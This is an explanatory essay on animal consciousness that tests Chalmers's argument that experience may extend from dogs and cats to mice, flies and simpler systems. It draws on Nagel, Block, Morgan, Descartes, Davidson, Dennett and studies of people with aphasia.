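# From dogs and cats to mice, flies and simpler systems: which capacities does experience require?

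## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers on animal consciousness study which animals have experiences and what those experiences are like. Few of them doubt that dogs and cats have experiences. A dog that yelps when someone treads on its paw seems to feel pain, and a cat at a window seems to see the birds outside. Doubt grows for animals less like people, and many researchers are unsure whether a fly or a worm feels or sees anything, or only processes signals.

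The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* that he found it hard to see why the intuitions that dogs and cats have experience should not extend to mice, flies or simpler systems. Such systems may lack language, a rich stock of concepts, the ability to introspect (to be aware of one's own mental states, as distinct from the world) and perhaps a concept of self. Chalmers called these "frills" and asked why experience should require any of them.

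Chalmers gave the commentary at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in March 1994, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists it as "What is it Like to be a Thermostat?" Lloyd, also a philosopher, had proposed that a connectionist network (a web of simple units that pass activation to one another) can model consciousness. His example was NETtalk, a network that turns written English into speech sounds, though he conceded that NETtalk itself has no experience. In *Consciousness* (1995), his manifesto for the approach, Lloyd identified conscious states with patterns of activation across such units and stressed that a single pattern can carry several pieces of information at once, as a single glance does.

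Chalmers's passage about animals is a serious argument, and two years later, in lines that *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* quotes, he was still asking where consciousness should "wink out" on the way down from fish to thermostats. Other parts of the commentary are teasing, as when he asks why a thermostat, which has one unit, can't model consciousness if a network of five units can. On a web page of his *very old papers*, he recalls that most people at the time thought he was joking.

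### The argument in steps

Chalmers reaches the dogs and cats by elimination. He wants to know what kind of processing a system needs if it is to have experience, and he tries the obvious candidates in turn. The ability to report one's experiences is too strong, because dogs and cats cannot report and it seems reasonable to suppose that they have experience. The ability to think about one's own mental states is weaker, but to him it looks like a mark of reflective consciousness, the kind that takes one's own mind as its object, and not of the more basic kind. Sheer complexity does not help either. Life requires complexity, but only because adaptation and reproduction do, so anyone who thinks that experience requires complexity still has to say what the complexity is for. What survives the elimination is very little. Chalmers does not number his steps, but they can go in this order:

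1. Dogs and cats have experience.
2. Experience does not require language, a rich conceptual system, introspection or a concept of self.
3. In the human processes that give rise to experience, such as those behind colour vision, what seems most essential is that they make certain discriminations and make the information available to the overall system for the control of behaviour.
4. Mice, flies and much simpler systems can do this as well.
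5. So such systems may have experience.

Premise 3 contains two conditions, discrimination and global availability. A system discriminates between inputs when they put it in different internal states that can affect its behaviour. Information is globally available when the system as a whole can use it, not just one local mechanism. The pupil narrows in bright light, which is discrimination that serves a single reflex. Someone who sees that a tomato is red can use that information to pick it, leave the green one beside it, remember where the plant stands and come back tomorrow. A thermostat has only one thing to control, so it is not obvious that it has an "overall system" for information to be available to. The second condition may therefore exclude more than Chalmers suggests.

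Chalmers intends only a weak conclusion, that reasoning of this sort makes it seem "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a network or even a thermostat. The premises would not support much more, because "most essential" is ambiguous. If it means that experience requires these two features, a fly that discriminates and acts has met one condition among an unknown number. It follows that the fly has experience only if the two features are enough for experience, which assumes that nothing else is missing. Premise 2 rules out four candidates for what might be missing but leaves others, such as feelings of pleasure and pain or some particular organisation of the brain. The argument therefore works best as a challenge to anyone who accepts experience in dogs and denies it in flies to name what the fly lacks and explain why experience depends on it.

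Premise 1 also supports premise 2 only partly. If dogs have experience but no language, then experience does not require language. But dogs may not lack the other three capacities. Chalmers says only that it is "not implausible" that a dog has visual experiences and entirely lacks the concepts to monitor them. A dog may have a fair number of concepts and some sense of itself, so the claim that experience does not require these capacities needs other support.

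### Experience and what it is easy to confuse it with

The word "consciousness" covers several things, and the argument concerns only one of them. Nagel gave the standard description of it in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), where he writes that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, something it is like *for* the organism. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers applies the same phrase to single mental states, such as the felt quality of redness, the sound of a clarinet, the smell of mothballs and pain. He calls this "experience". Ned Block calls it phenomenal consciousness, and in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) he admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only offer near-synonyms and point to cases. Most readers know from the examples what he means,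 but nobody can settle whether a fly has experience by consulting the definition.

Wakefulness is the easiest thing to distinguish from experience, because someone who dreams of falling is having an experience while asleep. People sometimes call an animal "conscious" when they mean only that it is awake. Many kinds of animals, including insects, have cycles of sleep and waking, so a fly can be conscious in this sense, but that doesn't show whether it feels anything.

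Access consciousness is Block's term for a represented content being available for reasoning and for the rational control of action. A driver who sees a red light can infer that the cross traffic is about to move, can brake, and can tell the passenger why. Block lists availability for speech as a third mark of access but does not require it, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. His notion is more demanding than the global availability of premise 3. Chalmers requires only that information be available for controlling behaviour, whereas Block requires availability for reasoning and for rational control, so a fly could well meet Chalmers's condition without meeting Block's.

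Sentience, as used here, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a burnt paw. Looking at a grey wall with complete indifference is also an experience, but it feels neither good nor bad. A creature that had only experiences like that would have experience without sentience. Jonathan Birch and his co-authors note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* that some writers use "sentience" for experience of every kind.

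Self-consciousness is a family of abilities that differ greatly in what they demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes several. An animal may track which changes in its senses come from its own movements, so that the world does not seem to move whenever it turns its head. It may be aware of its body as an object, as a cat perhaps is when it judges whether it will fit through a gap. Another ability is awareness of one's own mental states, such as noticing that one is bored, which Chalmers calls introspection. The others are awareness of how others see one and awareness of oneself as a character in a life story, as when someone recalls a childhood as their own. Birch and his co-authors expect the simplest of these abilities to be very common among animals and the last to be rare, perhaps found only in humans. The claim that dogs lack self-consciousness is therefore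 unclear unless it specifies which kind.

Although these concepts are distinct, one thing can still be evidence of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of fever and influenza. Either can occur without the other, but a fever still gives a doctor some reason to suspect influenza. Similarly, signs that an animal has access to information, or some understanding of its own body, may raise the probability that it has experience, even though neither ability is the same as experience. Researchers call such signs markers.

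### Whether there is experience, and what it is like

It is easy to confuse the question of which animals have experience at all with the question of what a given animal's experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first the Distribution Question and the second the Phenomenological Question. Nagel's essay on bats is about the second. He assumes that bats have experience, since they are mammals and their experience is no more in doubt than that of mice or whales. He argues that a human being cannot work out what perceiving the world by echolocation is like. Imagining oneself with webbed arms and poor eyesight shows only what it would be like for a *person* to behave as a bat does.

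This second difficulty does not answer the first question, because our failure to imagine being a fly is a poor reason to conclude that a fly has no experience. Nagel points out that a sighted and hearing person cannot grasp the inner life of someone deaf and blind from birth, yet does not doubt that there is one. Intelligent Martians who could form no idea of human experience would likewise be wrong to conclude that humans have none. Privacy could also undermine the Distribution Question, but only on the further assumption, spelled out by Birch and his co-authors, that experience helps to explain no behaviour except talk. If experience also helps to explain how an animal guards a wound or weighs one risk against another, such behaviour can count as evidence of experience.

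Nagel chose bats over wasps or flounders because, he observed, people gradually lose faith that there is any experience as they travel down the tree of life. He was describing how people react, and did not offer a principle for where to stop attributing experience. Chalmers's challenge, twenty years later, is to say whether such a principle exists.

A third question is *why* any physical process comes with experience, and it should be kept separate from the other two. Chalmers insists that pointing to discrimination and control does nothing to answer it. He thinks simple models are useful because they make this plain, and that a more complicated model would do no more to close the gap between process and experience. But researchers can make progress on which creatures have experience without closing that gap, much as people could tell which substances burn long before they knew what burning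 was.

### How to test a requirement

Premise 2 is that certain capacities are not necessary for experience. Premise 3, on its strong reading, is that certain others are sufficient. One way to check both kinds of claim is the dissociation test, which involves looking for cases where either experience or the capacity is present without the other.

A single clear case of experience without language would show that experience doesn't require language. Similarly, a single clear case of discriminating and acting without experience would show that these capacities aren't sufficient for experience. Necessity and sufficiency have to be tested separately. If a creature without language feels pain, then language isn't necessary for experience, but we still don't know whether everything that has language has experience. Cases where a capacity and experience occur together are weak evidence for either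 claim. Healthy adults have both language and experience, but they also have livers, and that doesn't show that experience requires a liver.

Block gives an example of access without experience and one of experience without access. The first builds on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. Block imagines a patient who, without being prompted, knows that there is an X on the blind side and can use this knowledge in reasoning, but has no visual experience of the X. In the second example, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's account, this person heard the drill all along but gained access to what they were hearing only at noon.

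Neither case is decisive, for reasons that apply to dissociation tests generally. The super-blindsighted patient is hypothetical, and Block says he knows of no real instance, so the example shows that the two concepts differ but leaves open whether the two things ever occur separately. The drill case is familiar, but a sceptic can say that before noon the brain registered the noise without any experience of it. A dissociation test works only where there is an independent way to tell whether experience is present. People can usually tell us, but we have nothing so direct for animals, so a dog counts as a case of experience without language only for someone who already accepts premise 1. Human patients who have lost a capacity avoid that problem, but they show only that experience can *continue* without the capacity, not that it could have begun without it.

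The first of two cautions about using the test is that a capacity may be necessary for some experiences but not for experience as such. Guilt, for example, plausibly requires a concept of self, because it is hard to see how a creature could feel guilty without some idea of itself as having done something it should not have done. It does not follow that a toothache requires one too. Many people who argue that animals lack experience show convincingly that animals could not be in some sophisticated human state, and then draw a conclusion about experience in general.

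The second caution is that having a capacity differs from using it. The difference matters most for introspection, because higher-order theories hold that a creature experiences a state only if it represents itself as being in that state or, in a weaker version, only if it can do so. Chalmers remarks that people seem to experience the fringes of their visual field without thinking about those experiences. If he is right, that counts against the version that requires ongoing introspection, but not against the version that requires only the ability, since they could turn their attention to the edge of the visual field whenever they liked. Refuting the weaker version requires a creature that has experience but lacks the ability altogether, and Chalmers offers the dog as a candidate.

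## Why we ascribe experience to dogs and cats

Chalmers assumes without argument that dogs and cats have experience. Whether his challenge about flies succeeds depends on why people believe this, because they may be relying on features that dogs have and flies lack.

Some people infer that dogs have experience by analogy with themselves, and the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan added an intermediate step, reasoning from himself to other people and then to animals. Others argue that experience best explains what dogs do, or point to the ancestry and brain structure that dogs share with humans. Still others think no argument is necessary, because anyone can see that a yelping dog is in pain.

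### A dog, a mouse and a fly

Suppose a dog, a mouse and a fly each injure a leg. The dog yelps, limps, licks the wound and snaps at anyone who touches it. The mouse also licks the wound and keeps its weight off the leg. The fly makes no recognisable cry, but injury can change its behaviour too. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, report that painful stimuli can make fruit flies more vigilant and hypersensitive to stimuli that were not painful before, much as happens to people with chronic pain. Fruit flies also learn to associate an odour with something harmful and then avoid that odour.

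The argument from analogy starts from one's own experience. Someone who has cut a foot knows that it hurt and that the pain went with limping and flinching. A dog with a cut foot also limps and flinches, so its foot probably hurts too. Auguste Forel, a Swiss psychiatrist whose 1902 essay on ants Chittka and colleagues take as their model, pointed out that people have direct access only to their own experience. Anyone who relies on analogy to credit other people with minds therefore can't object in principle to using it for animals. But the argument generalises from a single case, and it gets weaker as the resemblance to that case decreases. A mouse, with its racing heart, quick breathing and four limbs, resembles a person about as closely as a dog does, but a fly resembles a person less.

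In *The Animal Mind* (1908), the psychologist Margaret Washburn considered what anger might be like for a wasp. Human anger consists largely of sensations such as a quickened heartbeat, altered breathing and tense muscles. A wasp has a very different circulation, no lungs, and an external skeleton. Washburn concluded that we can form no adequate idea of what its anger is like. Her argument concerns what the wasp's experience is like, not whether it has any, but the comparison also shows how few of the bodily resemblances between people and dogs extend to insects.

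Morgan tried to base the argument on more than the observer's own case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Birch and his co-authors describe the "double inductive" method of Morgan's 1894 textbook. The observer first examines his own mind, then infers that similar behaviour in other people has similar psychological causes, and finally extends this inference to other animals. Studying other people first helps because they can talk. An observer can compare how hundreds of people limp with what they report before drawing any conclusion about a dog. But the dog can't confirm the conclusion, and a mistake about people will carry over to the dog. For instance, a reflex pulls a person's hand off a hot stove before they feel anything, but people often suppose they moved it because it hurt. Someone who makes this mistake will also be too quick to infer pain when a dog jerks its paw away or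 a fly jerks its leg.

An inference to the best explanation compares the possible explanations of a behaviour and accepts the one that accounts for the most with the fewest arbitrary assumptions. In Birch's (2025) dialogue *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, a character who seeks a middle way between credulity and scepticism first applies this reasoning to other people. They might be faking all their talk of feelings, they might use the same words for inner processes that feel like nothing, or they might feel much as we do. The first two explanations assume a deep difference between oneself and everyone else, for which there is no evidence. The character then applies the same reasoning to children who cannot yet talk, and to a dog that chases a ball. If excitement moves people to behave in this way, it is arbitrary to suppose that some unfelt counterpart of excitement moves the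 dog.

A gulf in experience between dogs and mice would be just as arbitrary. A gulf between people and flies would be less arbitrary, because flies already differ from us so much in body, brain and ancestry. The inference also requires experience to affect behaviour, since otherwise experience could not explain what animals do. Birch and his co-authors recount William James's argument that it does. Our pains and pleasures generally match what is bad and good for us, which is why burns hurt but breathing doesn't. Natural selection could have produced this match only if feelings affected what animals did.

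Shared ancestry supports ascribing experience to mice as much as to dogs. Dogs, mice and people inherited the same basic brain plan from a common mammalian ancestor, and it would be surprising if that plan supported pain in only some of them. Rodents are slightly more closely related to humans than dogs and cats are. Washburn knew of no good experimental evidence that cats have ideas, by which she meant mental images of past experience that guide action, but she thought their nervous systems were similar enough to ours that cats are probably conscious.

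Ancestry gives little reason to ascribe experience to flies. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than half a billion years ago, and their brains have no cortex. But large-scale anatomy can be a poor guide to what an animal can do. Chittka and colleagues note that chimpanzees have the brain areas that humans use to produce and understand speech, yet do not speak. Different structures may also do similar work. Some researchers have suggested that connections in the fly's mushroom bodies, which are centres for learning, play the part in learning about harm that the amygdala and hippocampus play in mammals. This supports experience in flies only if experience depends on what a brain does and not on how it evolved.

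Finally, many people would say that they see the dog's pain directly, as they see that a friend is upset, rather than infer it. Another of Birch's characters takes this view and thinks it a mistake to wait for scientific approval before we sympathize. But creatures far simpler than dogs give the same impression. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the zoologist H. S. Jennings described it in observers of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that backs away from harmful things and tries one direction after another until it finds a way out. He wrote that an observer "involuntarily recognizes it as a little subject" that acts in ways like our own. He added that researchers train themselves to suppress this impression, and that thorough study tends to bring it back stronger than before.

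People also see intentions and feelings in an animated triangle, as Birch's sceptic points out, so the impression that an animal has feelings is not enough by itself to show that it does. The impression is unreliable even for the animals we know best, since people often misread the facial expressions of other mammals. It is weaker with mice because they are small and with flies because their faces do not move, though neither fact has much to do with what the animals feel. Owners can be confident even without a face to read. Birch observes that people do not seriously doubt that their pet tarantulas have feelings. In an earlier version of the dialogue, the sceptic admits that a habit of seeing human features in animals explains confidence about dogs better than confidence about tarantulas.

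The evidence for experience is therefore only slightly weaker in mice than in dogs. A mouse lacks an expressive face and an owner who has watched it for years, but it has a mammalian brain and much of the same behaviour. A fly lacks most of the anatomical and bodily resemblance, so the case for its experience has to rest mainly on inference to the best explanation. That makes it important to know how much of a fly's behaviour researchers can explain without supposing that it feels anything.

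### Morgan's canon

Morgan worried that his own method would make people too generous to animals. In one of his examples, which Washburn retells, a fox terrier was trying to pull a crooked stick through a fence. The dog never worked out that it should push the stick back to free the crook. It tugged at one part after another until it happened to seize the crook and break it off. A passer-by who had watched for two minutes called it a clever dog that knew where the hitch was. Such stories also tend to survive because they are unusual. Edward Thorndike, another early experimenter, remarked that nobody writes to a professor about the thousands of cats that sit helplessly yowling, but one cat that claws at a doorknob turns up in all the books.

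To correct for this, Morgan proposed the rule that psychologists now call Morgan's canon, under which an action should not be explained by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one would explain it. Washburn illustrates the rule with a dog that cowers and whines when its owner catches it stealing. The dog may feel remorse at having fallen below a moral standard, it may imagine the punishment to come, or it may simply feel frightened and uncomfortable because of past punishments, without knowing exactly why. Under the canon, the last explanation is preferred, provided that it accounts for what the dog does.

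On Washburn's reading, all three explanations of the guilty-looking dog attribute a feeling to it, and applying the canon means choosing the simplest feeling. Birch and his co-authors point out that many later commentators instead treated the canon as an objection to animal consciousness in general. Washburn thought that nobody could prove the absence of consciousness in even the simplest living things. To conclude from the canon that the dog feels nothing, one has to add two assumptions that don't follow from it: that feeling is itself a "higher" faculty, and that some process without feeling explains the behaviour equally well.

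Washburn also gives an unusually modest defence of the rule. She accepts that simple explanations aren't more likely to be true, because nature doesn't always take the path that seems simplest to us. She compares the canon to tipping a boat one way because somebody is pulling on the opposite side. This defence depends on the assumption that the pull comes mainly from one side, but there are biases in the other direction too. Birch's credulous character cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who called the human tendency to deny mental continuity with other animals "anthropodenial". He also mentions our tendency to exaggerate how sophisticated human behaviour is, which makes other animals look worse by comparison. Correcting for only one bias could therefore leave a psychologist further from the truth.

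### What the sceptics dispute

The modern sceptics whom Birch and his co-authors discuss mostly question the evidence for experience in dogs, without claiming that dogs lack it. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist, argues that a "defensive survival circuit" controls much of what we call the fear response in humans and other mammals, and that this circuit is entirely distinct from the mechanisms of conscious experience. On this account, when a person freezes at the sight of a snake, one system produces the freezing and another produces the feeling of fear. A dog that freezes has the circuit, but its freezing doesn't show that it feels fear. LeDoux regards verbal report as the gold standard of evidence, and dogs can't report what they feel.

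The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Cecilia Heyes point out that similar behaviour, even in closely related species, doesn't guarantee that similar processes produce it. In learned helplessness, for example, an animal that has suffered repeated, inescapable shocks stops trying to get away even when it could. Such an animal looks dejected and is easy to pity, but as Chittka and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have also produced the state in rats with severed spines and in headless cockroaches. Antidepressants relieve it in some intact insects. Chittka and colleagues think it unlikely that the drugs would do so in an animal with a disconnected brain, but this expectation doesn't come from a comparison of the two.

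Marian Dawkins, who studies animal welfare, writes that the explanatory gap between brain processes and experience "is as wide as ever", and that wanting to close it is not enough. The gap is a reason for modesty about every animal, not just flies, but researchers can gather evidence about which animals are in pain without closing it.

Birch's sceptic combines several of these doubts into a demand about scientific method. In everyday life we infer a walker from a line of footprints, but the sceptic holds science to a standard from the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel, under which an explanation may cite only causes that we have independent reason to believe exist and can produce the effect. He thinks nobody has shown this for conscious states. The moderate character replies that each of us knows it from experience. His enjoyment of his last visit to the Musée d'Orsay, for example,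 made him return. The sceptic answers that psychology made progress by refusing such first-person evidence. By the end, the two agree that the argument for animal consciousness requires relaxing an old scientific rule, but disagree about whether this is worth the risk. The sceptic can still believe in everyday life that his own dog is conscious.

The philosopher Michael Tye argues that similar effects are evidence of similar causes unless something defeats the inference. This rule puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. Pain causes people to limp and guard a wound, so when a dog does the same, we should prefer the hypothesis that pain is the cause. The hypothesis remains unproven, but we should give it up only if we find a reason to think that the dog differs from people in a way that matters.

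Tye's rule, that we may infer like causes from like effects unless we have evidence against doing so, answers Povinelli and Heyes fairly well. They are right that like effects can have unlike causes, but that possibility alone does not defeat the inference. The headless cockroach does defeat it for that particular behaviour, because there the effect occurs without a brain. LeDoux's objection is more serious, because the rule needs a human case in which experience causes the behaviour. If he is right that feeling doesn't cause freezing even in humans, we cannot use the rule to infer fear from a dog's freezing. His argument doesn't automatically extend to dogs' other behaviour. A person who favours a sore foot for a week, or chooses a longer route to spare it, seems to do so because the foot hurts, and nothing about a circuit for defensive reactions shows otherwise.

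It is hard to think of a defeater for the mouse that would not also apply to the dog. For the fly, there are several candidates, such as its tiny brain and its lack of a cortex. Whether they defeat the inference depends on whether experience requires a cortex or a brain of a certain size, which is part of the dispute. Tye's rule helps clarify what someone who denies experience in flies has to show, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

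### Following the chain in both directions

Descartes used a version of Chalmers's question about where to stop in a letter to the Marquess of Newcastle in November 1646, to argue that animals do not think. He was replying to Montaigne and others who credited animals with understanding. Descartes wrote that people walk, eat and ward off blows without thinking about it, so animals could do such things without thought too. He also wrote that dogs and cats scratch the earth as if to bury their excrement but hardly ever bury it, which he took as a sign that they act by instinct.

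Descartes then considered the objection that animals' organs are not very different from ours, so some thought may be attached to them, though of a much less perfect kind. This objection anticipates the argument from brain structure. He answered that if animals thought as we do, they would have immortal souls as we do. He thought this unlikely because anyone who grants such thought to some animals has no reason to deny it to the rest, and creatures such as oysters and sponges are "too imperfect for this to be credible".

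Descartes's conclusion concerns thought, and it is not clear that he meant to deny that animals have experience. In the same letter he allows that dogs, horses and monkeys express fear, hope and joy. Yet in a letter to the diplomat Chanut ten weeks later, he describes a passion as a confused thought that some motion of the nerves arouses in the soul. If that description applied to animals, a creature without thought could have only the bodily side of fear. Birch and his co-authors advise caution about attributing to Descartes the view that there is nothing it is like to be an animal. But Descartes's argument has the same form if one replaces thought with experience.

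In his 1874 lecture *Body and mind*, the mathematician W. K. Clifford started with the animals nearest to us and worked towards simpler ones. He said we cannot help ascribing a consciousness like our own to the nearest animals. He thought that some nervous messages run straight from the senses to the muscles, while others detour through the brain along what he called the loop-line, where consciousness accompanies the activity. More of a cat's messages take the direct route than a person's do, but the cat still has some loop-line, and simpler animals have less. Clifford thought nobody could point to a stage in evolution at which mental facts, so different in kind from physical ones, had suddenly appeared. He concluded that even an amoeba must have something of the same nature as our consciousness, though inconceivably simple. Since living matter arose from lifeless matter by continuous steps,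 he argued, something of the kind must accompany every motion of matter.

Clifford called what accompanies the motion of matter "quasi-mental" rather than claiming that stones have minds, and he argued in the same lecture that there is very probably no mind without a brain. His argument extends the ingredients of experience down to matter, but it does not show that a simple creature has experience in the sense that a dog does. It is also weak at one step, because the loop-line could dwindle to nothing gradually, as a tail can over many generations, without a sudden jump. Clifford would reply that even the smallest mental fact is so unlike a physical one that its first appearance would be a jump, but evolution alone does not support that view of mind and matter.

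Jennings, who studied the simplest animals under a microscope, found that organisms from amoeba and bacteria up to man react negatively to powerful and injurious things, and that the behaviour of lower and higher organisms does not differ in kind. He was convinced that if *Amoeba* were a large animal that people encountered every day, its behaviour would lead them at once to credit it with pleasure, pain, hunger and desire "on precisely the same basis" as they credit the dog. He suggested that if it were as large as a whale, thinking of it as a hungry beast of prey might save somebody's life. We attribute consciousness to dogs partly because doing so helps us predict their behaviour, and it would help us predict a giant amoeba's behaviour too.

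Jennings wrote that objective evidence could hardly be more favourable to the view that consciousness exists throughout the animal kingdom, but that no increase in such evidence could ever settle the question, and he did not conclude that an amoeba feels. His comparison also does less than it seems to weaken the case for ascribing experience to dogs but not to amoebas. The basis he describes is an observer's impression and the usefulness of a way of thinking. A dog has more in its favour, including a mammalian brain and behaviour much richer than an amoeba's. An amoeba may pass a test because it feels or because the test is poor.

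The same choice arises for the chain as a whole, because three claims conflict: that dogs have experience, that oysters do not, and that there is nowhere to draw a line between them. Descartes gave up only the first claim, and Clifford gave up only the second, at least as regards the ingredients of experience. Their arguments have the same structure, so choosing between them depends on how confident one is in each claim. Descartes thought it absurd that an oyster should have an immortal soul. That does sound absurd, but it is much less absurd that an oyster should feel some faint discomfort. Without the premise about souls, most people today will be surer that dogs feel than that oysters do not.

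One can also give up the third claim and hold that there is a line, or a blurred boundary, somewhere along the way. Washburn doubted that anyone could find it. Animals differ from us by degrees in both structure and speed of learning, and she saw no degree of difference at which one could say that the animals above have minds and those below do not. But even if degrees of resemblance reveal no line, there could still be one where some particular capacity first appears. Descartes believed that such a line separates humans from all other animals, because only people, he wrote, use words or other signs for anything besides expressing their passions.

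## Is language required?

Someone who agrees with Descartes that having language makes an important difference could mean one of three things. Language may be necessary for experience, so that a creature without it feels nothing. It may be necessary for thought, which leaves open whether a creature that cannot think can still feel. Or it may be necessary only for good evidence of experience, in which case dogs may well feel pain even though nobody can establish it. Chalmers, who listed language among the "frills", has to reject only the first claim. Most of the famous arguments about animals and language concern thought or evidence instead.

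### Descartes's test

In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes wrote that a well-made machine could pass for an animal but never for a person. It might utter words, or even cry out when somebody touched it, but it could "never arrange its speech in various ways" to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. Parrots and magpies also fail this test, because they pronounce words without showing that they think what they are saying. The test doesn't require a voice, so people born deaf pass it by inventing signs to make themselves understood.

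Descartes meant the test to detect thought. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, points out that Descartes presented the step from "it does not speak" to "it does not think" as plainly convincing, and could hardly have said the same of the step to "it does not feel". In a 1649 letter to the English philosopher Henry More, Descartes said that he was talking about thought, not sensation, and that he did not deny sensation to any animal, insofar as it depends on a bodily organ. He also conceded that he could not prove that animals have no thought, since the human mind does not reach into their hearts.

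Descartes's wider philosophy makes this hard to maintain. He divided the world into thinking minds and extended matter, so an animal without a mind is only matter, and its hunger can only be muscles contracting and limbs moving. Cottingham thinks that Descartes never clearly separated consciousness from self-consciousness. For Descartes, seeing counted as thought only when it came with a reflective awareness of seeing. Cottingham himself holds that a cat can be in pain without the full awareness that would let it reason "I am in pain, therefore I am". If Descartes did deny feeling to animals, his reason must lie in this division between mind and matter, because the language test gives him none.

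### Davidson on belief

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known modern argument that animals without language have no beliefs, in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). He discusses a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, and the dog, which has missed this, barks up at the oak. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson thinks the dog has no beliefs at all, for these reasons:

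1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many others.
2. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature can have the concept of belief only if it has language.
4. So a creature without language has no beliefs, and none of the desires and intentions that depend on beliefs.

Premise 1 rests on the thought that a belief about a tree requires some idea of what trees are, for example that they grow, have leaves and can burn. Davidson did not insist on any particular list of such beliefs. He accepted that this premise alone does not rule out beliefs in dogs, since a creature's behavior might show a rich network of beliefs.

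Davidson defended premise 2 with an example. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then find the pocket empty. He says you are surprised because you notice that your belief was false, and that you could not notice this without some idea of a belief as something that can be true or false. According to premise 3, people get this idea by talking to each other. When two people talk about the same object and find that they disagree about it, they learn the difference between how things seem to someone and how they are. Davidson admitted that he could not show that language is the only way to get this idea, though he could not think of another.

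Premise 2 is doubtful. A dog that finds its bowl empty may stop, sniff and search elsewhere without thinking about its own earlier belief. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that the argument relies on an unclear notion of "the concept of belief". If the phrase keeps one clear meaning throughout, at least one premise is false. The premises are all true only if its meaning changes between them, which makes the argument invalid. If having the concept requires understanding that other people can be mistaken, for instance, toddlers who do not yet understand this would seem to have no beliefs. With a less demanding concept, it is no longer clear why having it should require language.

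A case of brain damage also provides some evidence against premise 3. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* describes a patient, PH, whose severe loss of grammar extended to sentences with embedded clauses, such as "she thinks that the box is empty". PH still did almost perfectly on tasks about other people's false beliefs. This shows that the concept of belief can survive the loss of grammar, but PH had learned language before losing much of it, so the case doesn't show that the concept could develop without language.

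Even if Davidson is right about belief, his conclusion applies to experience only if whatever has experience also has beliefs. Experience is not a kind of belief, since two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, and a tooth can ache although its owner believes a dentist who says nothing is wrong with it. It could still be that only creatures with beliefs have experiences, but Davidson's reasons don't support this, because they depend on the contrast between true and false, and a toothache is neither. Even if, as Wittgenstein remarked, a dog can expect its master to beat it but not that its master will beat it tomorrow, the dog can still be frightened now.

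Higher-order theories would supply a different bridge, but whether they are right is a question about introspection.

### Dennett's doubts

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, went further than Davidson, because his doubts concern experience directly. In his essay "Animal Consciousness: What Matters and Why" (1995), he argued that for there to be something it is like to be a creature, its brain must organise information in a way that gives it powers such as reflection. He thought that humans acquire this organisation quickly after birth, largely through language and culture, and that no other species acquires it.

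In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett disagreed with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. He thought that we would understand the lion perfectly well but learn little from it about ordinary lions, because language would have made its mind so different from theirs. He added that language might give the lion a mind for the first time.

That last suggestion needs more support than the rest. If language transforms experience, then a lion's experience is very different from ours, but it does not follow that a lion has none. Block objected similarly to the view that consciousness is a cultural construction. He noted that culture affects our feet, since people who have always gone barefoot have different feet from people who wear tight shoes, but nobody thinks culture created feet. He suspected that Dennett was describing the ability to monitor and reflect on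 one's own mind, not phenomenal consciousness.

Dennett would reply that once we have described all such abilities, there is nothing else for the word "experience" to refer to. His doubt about animals therefore depends on a general theory of consciousness that many philosophers reject. Still, his claim that language creates the required organisation can be partly tested. If he is right, people with little or no language should lack the powers he has in mind.

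### People without language

People with global aphasia, the most severe loss of language from brain damage, can barely speak or understand sentences. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases in which such people can still do arithmetic, plan, find their way around, reason about causes and work out what somebody else believes. Brain scans of healthy people fit these cases, since the areas that respond to language are largely inactive during every form of thinking that researchers have tested.

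Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, added a test of logic in two men with extensive damage to the language areas: S.A., aged 78, who had lived with aphasia for about three decades, and G.S., aged 50. Both performed at or near chance on tests of grammar. They had trouble with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only word order shows who did the splashing. In one task they saw a list of numbers turn into another list, for example 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to discover the rule. S.A. found 19 rules out of 25 and G.S. found 39 out of 40, about as well as healthy people do. In another task they chose the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. They got 25 and 26 right out of 30, well above the average for their ages.

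These men had not lost all of their language. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that S.A. could not name any of the pictures aloud, but he could write the names of 24 out of 60 and match many words to pictures. He therefore still had some words, but little of the grammar that complex thought would need if people thought in sentences.

Several studies, including *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, link language loss with poorer reasoning, which seems to point the opposite way. Kean and colleagues answer that language areas lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, and a stroke often damages both. If so, language loss and poor reasoning will tend to occur together even if neither causes the other. One person who has lost language and still reasons well is therefore better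 evidence about whether reasoning needs language than many people who have lost both. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that Fedorenko and her co-authors go too far in separating language from complex thought, but he agreed that people do not need language to have thoughts.

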